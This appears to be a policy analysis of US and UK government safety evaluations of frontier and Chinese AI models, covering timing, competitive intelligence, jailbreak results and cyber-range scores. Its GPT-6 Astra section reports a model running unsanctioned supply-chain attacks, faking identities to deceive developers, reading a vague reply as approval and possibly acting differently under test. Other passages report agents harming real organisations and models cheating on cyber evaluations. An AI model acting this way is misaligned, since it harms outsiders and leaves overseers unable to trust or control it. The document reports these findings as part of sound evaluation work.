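In the o1 report, tools again helped o1 with sequence questions, although it remained a little below the experts. US AISI also asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer. Scored this way, o1 matched the experts. US AISI did not repeat this with the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

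The testers rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list. Most models then did worse, which suggests that some of their multiple-choice success came from eliminating wrong options. Many of o1's wrong answers were nearly right, such as 380 instead of 379.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the Claude report's biology and safeguards results raise "alarming questions". Claude's improvement with tools does show that testing a model without them can underestimate it. But the test questions were about general research, and US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, the agency wrote that it remained uncertain how the model's biological capabilities translated into real-world risks.

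Tools also significantly improved o1-preview's answers to sequence questions, so the effect did not depend on a secret of Anthropic's training. Any rival laboratory could have connected its own model to the same software and checked whether the scores rose. The report may have encouraged some to try sooner.

UK AISI also tested both models in biology, but the institutes wrote in both reports that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and gave no reason. A competitor can learn very little from the omission, because the results might have been worrying, the questions might have been too sensitive to describe, or the tests might have worked badly. Since UK AISI withheld its findings on both the October Claude and o1, a reader could not use the omission to guess which model was more capable in biology.

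The developers probably knew more than the public, because the institutes gave them initial findings before release, and these may have included the British biology results. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI each learned how their own model had performed but not how the other's had.

### The safeguards finding

Both institutes got around the safeguards they tested on the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When US AISI asked harmful questions directly, the model gave no useful help 98% of the time. With publicly known jailbreaks, it answered most of the harmful requests. UK AISI used both public and privately developed attacks, and concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

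Anthropic's addendum had not included this result. Anthropic had reported that the model correctly refused 89% of a set of toxic requests, down from 96% for the June version, and that its internal testers found slightly lower rates of harm overall. The government tests measured something different, because a model can refuse most ordinary harmful requests and still comply when someone deliberately tries to trick it.

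Even so, competitors already had good reason to expect the result. The institutes described it as consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, and the public attacks were available to anyone. The institutes also tested only the safeguards built into the model, not other ways a developer can prevent misuse, such as monitoring accounts and banning users.

UK AISI reported that an attack it had prepared for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked, unchanged, on the October version. Of two other attacks, one worked better on the new version and one worked worse. A competitor could conclude that Anthropic had not fixed every known weakness between the two releases, but could not tell whether its safeguards had become stronger or weaker overall.

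To limit the harm from disclosing that the safeguards had failed, the institutes left out the details of the attacks and referred to them only by labels, which differed between the American and British parts of the report. They were presumably worried mainly about misuse by the public, since a competing laboratory would have had staff who could find jailbreaks themselves.

The December report has no section on safeguards. The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version, so testing its safeguards would have shown little about the product. Without that section, a competitor could not use the reports to compare OpenAI's safeguards with Anthropic's.

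### Test methods that competitors could copy

Competitors could use the institutes' methods long after the scores were out of date. US AISI and UK AISI described how they had changed the public tests. In the machine-learning test, for example, US AISI left out four of the original 13 tasks because an agent would have spent too much time getting a first solution to work. It also added a check that let the agent confirm its answer was in the correct format.

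US AISI printed the full instructions for its automatic grader, a language model that rated answers to harmful requests from one to five for helpfulness. An earlier version had often given perfect marks to answers that staff considered not very useful. The staff graded 50 examples by hand and revised the instructions until the grader's scores matched theirs reasonably well. Another developer could adopt the instructions and save some of this work. It would need its own grading model, because US AISI used the helpful-only Claude, which would not refuse to read harmful material.

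The institutes also showed how performance changed with the length of an attempt. When US AISI counted only successes within 50 messages instead of 100, the October Claude's average success rate on the public cyber challenges fell by less than one percentage point. o1 kept solving more challenges as the limit rose, even after the other models had mostly stopped improving. This was a useful hint for a company deciding how much computing time to give its own agents. But it did not reveal how OpenAI had trained o1 to behave that way, and a customer could have made the same measurements.

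Copying evaluation methods is mostly harmless and arguably desirable, because governments and the public also benefit when more developers use good tools to test their models for dangerous skills. The risk is that a developer trains its model on the published tests, but most of UK AISI's cyber challenges were private. UK AISI published short descriptions of a few examples, which would help a developer prepare for similar challenges but would not reveal the answers.

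A foreign government reading the o1 report in December 2024 could also have learned which kinds of dangerous ability the British tests were likely to miss. UK AISI published a scale of cyber skill from zero to six, with the top two levels for the abilities of nation states. In the report, it acknowledged that most of its challenges were at levels one and two, that only two challenges reached expert level, and that none tested nation-state skills. It had no automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or of knowledge about critical national infrastructure.

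## How much depends on when a report appears?

Customers could already use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 when the institutes published their 2024 reports. Later reports have come out between one week and three months after a model's release. The exact delay matters little to a competitor compared with whether it can run the model at all and whether it can get the version the government tested. The delay matters more to defenders, buyers and legislators, because most of them run no tests and may be making decisions while they wait.

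### The dates

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it, so the table counts from the announcement for that model.

| Model | Released | Report published | Days between | What outsiders could use that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 | The public model |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 | The public model |
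| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 | The weights |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | The weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | About 7 | Nothing, except for chosen partners |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | By 12 June 2026 | At most 72 | The weights |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Under 30 | The public model, with safeguards |
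| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not released | 13 May 2026 | 36 | Nothing, except for chosen partners |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Mid-July 2026 | About 30 | The weights |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | A hosted service |
| GPT-6 Astra, behaviour | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 | The public model, with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber skills | 3 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 89 | The public model, with safeguards |

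Some of these dates are firmer than others. Epoch AI's later release date for o1 would cut that gap to one day. The limit for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and by 12 June it had counted three published US assessments of Chinese models, of which the V4 Pro evaluation was presumably the latest. The GLM-5.2 row refers to a British comparison of open and closed models, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

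### Why release matters more than the number of days

The value to rivals of a government report on a model falls steeply in the first days after the model's release and slowly after that. If the institutes had published their Claude results on 21 October 2024, the day before Anthropic released the model, competitors would have seen scores for a model they could not yet use. The institutes published on 19 November, after competitors had had four weeks to run public tests that take a few days. If the institutes had waited another four weeks, competitors would have lost almost nothing.

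The reports on Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 both came out about a week after the developer introduced the model, but a rival could have found out far more about Kimi K3 on its own. Moonshot AI was already running Kimi K3 as a service and had promised to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the report. An American laboratory could therefore start testing at once, although Moonshot's hosting set-up limited even the two governments to a selection of their cyber tests, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Laboratories that were not Anthropic's partners could not test Mythos Preview at all.

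Once a closed model is released, rivals can test only the version on sale. If an institute tested the model with its safeguards off, the result may still be new to rivals months later.

### How fast a score goes out of date

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In 2026 it found that the lead had changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. The 28-day wait for the Claude report is 57% of that time. UK AISI's December report on GPT-6 Astra took 89 days, by which time a typical leader has already lost its place. By then OpenAI itself had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which UK AISI tested at the same time.

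The seven-week figure matters less for the Chinese models, which trailed the American leaders by CAISI's measure. But their rank among Chinese models could still change while CAISI prepared a report. CAISI sensibly called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model "at the time of its release", since the report was published 36 days later.

Models' cyber skills have also been improving quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

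If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 15% in 28 days and about 54% in 89 days. A month-old score is therefore still a fair guide to how good the best models are, but a three-month-old score is a much poorer one, both for a rival judging its competitor and for a defender judging the threat.

### Mythos Preview, a model outsiders could not use

Before UK AISI published anything about Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already said the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Anthropic promised not to release the model to the public, but technology companies that joined its Project Glasswing could use it to find and fix vulnerabilities.

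UK AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* about a week after the announcement. The most important test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to complete takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

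UK AISI also reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in that network's ordinary office systems, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

Competitors knew from Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview was supposed to be exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. UK AISI then checked this independently. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that AISI had been giving models the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems on equal terms. A rival could not have gathered this evidence itself, because it had no access to the model.

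The results were much less useful as a guide to building such a model. UK AISI noted that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, which could encourage a rival to let its own agents use more tokens. But UK AISI had already published a separate study of this effect. It also warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a foreign government could not tell from the results whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

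Within weeks, another company had a model of similar measured ability. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That is too few attempts to distinguish its result statistically from Mythos Preview's three successes. On the expert-level challenges in the same evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%.

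OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.5, so competitors could try it. Digital Today notes, however, that the British results did not directly reflect how the public version would perform. UK AISI also reported that a second company had reached this level, which was probably more useful to companies further behind than to Anthropic, because it suggested that the ability did not depend on something only Anthropic knew. OpenAI must have trained most or all of GPT-5.5 before the Mythos results came out in mid-April, so those results cannot explain how it caught up.

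The launch of GPT-5.5 also made the Mythos results less valuable to a rival. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who observed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anyone could now buy access to a model of roughly the same strength, though with safeguards.

On 13 May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since the 95% intervals overlap, at about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%.

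The May update probably gave rivals more new information than any other British report that spring. Anthropic still considered the model too powerful for general release, and its April announcement could not have included results from a version tested later. Competitors learned that Anthropic had a newer version and that it could do something the April version had failed to do. With two dated results instead of one, they could better estimate how fast Anthropic was improving, which a company needs to know when deciding how much to spend on cyber.

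### GPT-6 Astra, tested before release and reported afterwards

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release but did not publish its findings until 28 September, 25 days after the release. OpenAI had disclosed a good deal in the meantime. *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Its examples included a chain of attacks that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

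According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the new model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI counted 34 of the more serious violations for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the software security company Socket.

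The British findings were less reassuring. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cyber tests in an environment that other language models simulated entirely, so nothing Astra did affected a real system. UK AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that should block such activity, and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra completed one against an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

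Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It still completed occasional attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. UK AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result.

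These results do not strictly contradict OpenAI's, because a model can behave better on average and worse in a particular situation. OpenAI counted violations across tens of thousands of tasks, while UK AISI recreated the kind of situation in which AI agents had recently attacked real organisations. On 9 September OpenAI had already added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

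Even the supply-chain finding was not entirely new on 28 September. Socket had described the British evaluation in early September, so attentive competitors could have known about it weeks before UK AISI published its own post. Rivals may therefore learn a result before the date on an institute's report.

A competitor that learns Astra attacks targets without permission might use the finding in its sales material, but cannot use it to build a stronger model. The finding was more useful to companies about to give Astra access to their systems. They could not have measured how it behaves without its classifiers, because customers could not switch them off.

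UK AISI's next report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), came out on 1 December, after Astra had been public for 89 days, and still contained results that no rival could have reproduced. It describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

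To reproduce this, a rival would have needed both UK AISI's private network and versions of the models without cyber safeguards. But it could have predicted some of the outcome, because OpenAI had disclosed the critical cyber rating in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertised better results than GPT-6 Astra's on a scientific benchmark at less than a third of the cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI found a similar saving on Zero Energy, where a typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The main surprise was that the models could now get into a well-protected network unaided.

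### What delay costs

After a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, defenders have limited time before anyone can download a model with the same skill. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the best open-weight models performed on cyber tests like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

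If open models take four to seven months to match a closed model, 13% to 23% of that time has passed when a report comes out 28 days after the closed model's release, and 42% to 73% has passed when it comes out after 89 days. The gap may be shorter for the newest skills, since UK AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

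In response to the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, advised all organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they cannot properly maintain them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. This suggests that defenders can act on a short early warning without waiting for a full capability profile.

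A security assessment published 36 or 40 days after a model's release comes too late for customers who adopt the model within days. CNAS describes how OpenClaw, a free program for building AI agents, spread across China in March 2026, with every major Chinese technology company launching its own version within days. The delay does less harm when few people adopt a model that quickly. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

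For legislators, how much a delay matters depends on the political calendar. Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models in the summer of 2026, and on 27 July AI companies published a letter about open-weight models, as CNAS (2026) noted in an August commentary. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before the letter. If CAISI and UK AISI had taken 36 days, as CAISI did with Kimi K2 Thinking, the assessment would have come out on 21 August.

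Delay is hardest to justify when a test has already caused trouble outside the laboratory. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. It attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The disclosure was unflattering to both models and competitors could read it, but other organisations testing the same models needed to know before they ran similar experiments.

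### The 72-hour proposal

In *Red Lines*, CNAS proposes that the Department of Commerce publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. CNAS argues that at least seven Chinese developers now have highly capable systems, and that they sell access cheaply and publish the weights for anyone to download. The assessments would cover weaknesses such as susceptibility to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of a user's AI agent, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

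CNAS's most persuasive point is that all three assessments published by June 2026 came out weeks or months after the models' release, and after CAISI had completed the technical analysis. If that is right, the government could publish much sooner without testing less. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published on 12 December, so at least 12 of the 36 days between the model's release and the report came after the evaluation. CAISI had to wait for some of that time because the report's comparison of first-month downloads needed data up to about 6 December.

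One argument against publishing quickly is that an institute usually gets access to a Chinese model only when everyone else does. Under the proposal, it would then have three days to set the model up, run the tests, check the results and get approval to publish. Some tests would barely fit in that time. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, although an institute with enough computers can do many runs at once.

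Checking the results is harder to speed up. UK AISI reported on its blog in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a hurried tester could count a cheat as a success. Testers can also make mistakes. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the attack easier than UK AISI had intended. UK AISI disclosed the error with the results, but a team with a three-day deadline might not have found it in time.

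The Kimi K3 assessment is the closest existing example of a fast report. It took seven days, and the institutes labelled it preliminary. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, whereas their estimates for other models drew on more tasks from several areas of cyber work. The institutes said this made the result less certain. They updated the page on 12 August. With three days instead of seven, they would presumably have had even less evidence.

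A rushed score that is too low could lead defenders to think they have more time than they do, and one that is too high could advertise the model. Errors would also damage CAISI's credibility with readers who already doubt its neutrality. The introduction to the Chinese translation of *Red Lines* warns that the text does not represent objective facts, and an official error would make such warnings more convincing.

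These objections have little to do with competitive intelligence. Anyone can test an open-weight model once its weights are released, so the US government reveals little by publishing quickly. The best compromise is probably to publish a few automated results within 72 hours, marked as provisional, and the full evaluation when it is ready. CNAS separately recommends a report on China's AI industry every six months, which could correct errors in the early results.

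Timing is easier to manage for American closed models, because an institute with early access can do the slow testing before release and publish on the day the model goes on sale. Defenders and buyers then get the findings without delay, and competitors learn them at most a few days before they could get them from their own tests. This does not work for a model like Mythos Preview, which had no public release date. The institute then has to weigh the benefit of warning defenders early against the risk of telling rivals about a model they cannot test.

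## What do US reports on Chinese models tell Beijing and the companies tested?

CAISI usually tests a Chinese open-weight model after its public release, so a Chinese laboratory could measure most of what CAISI publishes itself. The reports add CAISI's scores on its private tests and the US government's official estimate of how far ahead American models are. The Chinese government probably learns more from them about the US government than about Chinese AI. But the Commerce Department also uses the reports to persuade people to choose American models, which makes them less reliable as intelligence.

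### Three DeepSeek models, September 2025

America's AI Action Plan, a 2025 Trump administration policy document, directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

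V3.1 was DeepSeek's best model, and the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cyber and software engineering, at about 34 percentage points on Cybench, a public hacking test, and about 12 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks. CAISI also found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI planted malicious instructions to divert AI agents from their users' tasks, and agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was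 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so these weaknesses had not deterred many users.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

CAISI's report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was much shorter. CAISI printed the model's scores next to those of the three DeepSeek models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of the eight tests.

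| Test | DeepSeek R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

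CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That summary is rather harsh. Moonshot's model gained almost 14 points on one cyber test and nothing on the other, and its 93.1% on SMT 2025 was higher than any of the American models' scores. But OTIS-AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its lead of nearly seven points there amounts to about two problems.

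CAISI measured censorship by asking the model questions in four languages and checking whether its answers agreed with Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so readers can't compare these figures with the earlier ones.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

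CAISI's report on V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covered only capabilities and cost. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The last column shows how many percentage points V4 Pro trailed the best American model on each test.

| Test | Field | V4 Pro | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 0 |
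| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench, private | Software | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 39 |

V4 Pro was close to the best American model on six tests and more than 30 points behind on three others. DeepSeek's technical report included none of the last three tests.

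The near-tie in mathematics is weak evidence that DeepSeek had caught up. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests, so the tests were too easy to separate strong models from very strong ones.

The largest gap, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, is also the least certain. The benchmark consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges that CAISI took from a training platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro attempted only some of them, and CAISI statistically estimated its 32% score from those results.

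DeepSeek did better on cost than it had in September. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

### What the tested company learns

DeepSeek could get most of this diagnosis without CAISI's help. It has V4 Pro's weights and training data, and it can run the public tests as often as it likes. It may already have known about some of the weaknesses and left the relevant tests out of its technical report for that reason.

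The PortBench result was almost certainly new to DeepSeek, because CAISI built that test and keeps it private. V4 Pro did much worse on it than on the public software tasks. DeepSeek might conclude that its model does poorly on unfamiliar programming work and that its own tests miss the problem.

But DeepSeek can't tell from the score whether the model or CAISI's set-up is at fault. CAISI used a standard agent with a fixed budget of tokens, and it acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. The prompt also affected results in CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), where the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose.

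DeepSeek could learn more from building its own test of this kind than from CAISI's score. Its engineers could build one fairly quickly, run American models on it too, and read every failed attempt. DeepSeek mainly learns from the score that doing this would be worthwhile.

The security findings were easier to use. Any developer can try public jailbreaks on its own model, but an official report that R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests might persuade managers to spend money on the problem. It is unknown whether this happened at DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 came out nine months after the first report and resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against it. Z.ai may have acted on the DeepSeek report, but it could just as well have been preparing its model for business customers who want secure agents.

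CAISI's security results also don't apply directly to the services the companies sell. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters. It warns that the companies' hosted versions might perform differently, especially on security and safeguards. DeepSeek and Z.ai know what protections they add to their own services, but CAISI did not test those protections.

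### What other Chinese developers learn

A Chinese laboratory can judge a domestic rival's open-weight model most quickly by downloading and testing it. Moonshot could run every public test in CAISI's table on both Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, so it did not need CAISI to compare them. It could also look up the download figures, which CAISI took from Hugging Face.

A private test gives Chinese developers a comparison they can't make themselves. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, about two months after DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and said its ability on standard coding benchmarks was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (±4.5 points) and V4 Pro scored 43.8% (±5.4). Z.ai had apparently not overtaken DeepSeek at this kind of work, and CAISI found both models well behind the older Opus 4.6.

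DeepSeek might be concerned about cyber, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the CTF-Archive challenges, compared with the 32% that CAISI had estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Z.ai had published no cyber results, so CAISI's scores may have been the first that many Chinese competitors saw. Those competitors could have run the test themselves, though, because CAISI describes CTF-Archive as a public benchmark.

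The scores are of limited use to a Chinese developer planning its next model, because each report describes a finished model. By the time CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3. The developer needs to know what its rivals are working on, and CAISI has no access to their unreleased models.

### What the Chinese government learns

The Chinese government can ask Chinese companies how good their models are, but it has more trouble finding out what American officials think of those models. CAISI's reports provide some direct evidence. In May 2026, CAISI put the American lead at about eight months. In July, it found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at cyber as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American officials saw the gap as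 smaller in cyber than in AI generally.

CAISI can also test models in classified settings, and American officials may rely on figures they don't release. A Chinese analyst could therefore be wrong to assume that the published estimate of eight months is what those officials privately believe.

Beijing and the companies tested can also learn from changes in what CAISI publishes. The September 2025 report covered censorship and agent hijacking, and the December report still had a section on censorship. The V4 Pro report in May covered neither subject. The July report on GLM-5.2 had new material on hijacking and on whether the model would help with cyberattacks or answer sensitive biological questions, but nothing on censorship.

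Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the AI Action Plan specifically directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points, and asked whether CAISI would test future models for them. A reader in Beijing might infer that the administration now worries more about cyberattacks than about propaganda. But CAISI may have continued the censorship tests without publishing the results.

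China can learn about most of Washington's worries from other public documents, often in more detail. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use them, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want. With the last finding, the committee admitted a weakness, which is more useful to a foreign government than another benchmark score. The committee also included a classified annex, presumably for the information it considered most sensitive.

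Chinese readers study American documents to learn how Americans think about Chinese AI. The editors of the *Red Lines* translation on Huxiu recommended it for that purpose, and described its various "security threats" as arguments for getting the American state to suppress China. A Chinese official could read CAISI's reports the same way, and pay more attention to what the Commerce Department wants people to believe than to the scores.

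DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the Chinese government do not seem to have replied publicly in English to any of the three reports, though they may have replied in Chinese. State media have used other figures to argue that China is catching up. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that the gap was two to three months.

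### Is the lead really eight months?

CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and could not drop the tests on which V4 Pro did well. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a set-up error unlikely, at least on question-and-answer tests. The matching score is weaker evidence about the agent tests, where the software around the model matters more. Two of V4 Pro's three worst results came from those tests.

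CAISI fixed its tests in advance, but its choice of tests and weights still affected the result. In the V4 Pro evaluation, it gave each of the five fields equal weight, although cyber and abstract reasoning had only one test each and mathematics had three. The three tests with the largest gaps, out of nine, therefore carried half the total weight (20% for cyber, 20% for abstract reasoning and 10% for PortBench). Equal weighting is defensible, since three easy mathematics tests shouldn't count for more than one hard cyber test. But a tester who cared mainly about mathematics and science would have found a much shorter lag.

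Critics objected within days. Takoekino's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language article, reported that some called the method convenient and complained that nobody outside CAISI could reproduce the results because two of the nine tests were private. A developer known as Ex0bit denied that there was any gap.

Critics are right that outsiders can't check the full calculation, but the gap doesn't come only from the private tests. Takoekino cited CTF-Archive-Diamond as a private test with a large gap, although CAISI lists only PortBench and the semi-private ARC puzzles as held-out. Anyone who doubts the CTF-Archive-Diamond gap, the largest in the report, can try the hacking challenges on V4 Pro. Doing so would be useful because CAISI estimated the score from a sample.

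Keeping some tests private is still sensible, because models learn widely distributed ones. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds benchmarks with the US government, made this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An independent body with access to PortBench could rerun it and check the scores without publishing the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private puzzles are already outside CAISI's sole control, so DeepSeek's 46% on them is easier to trust than its 44% on PortBench.

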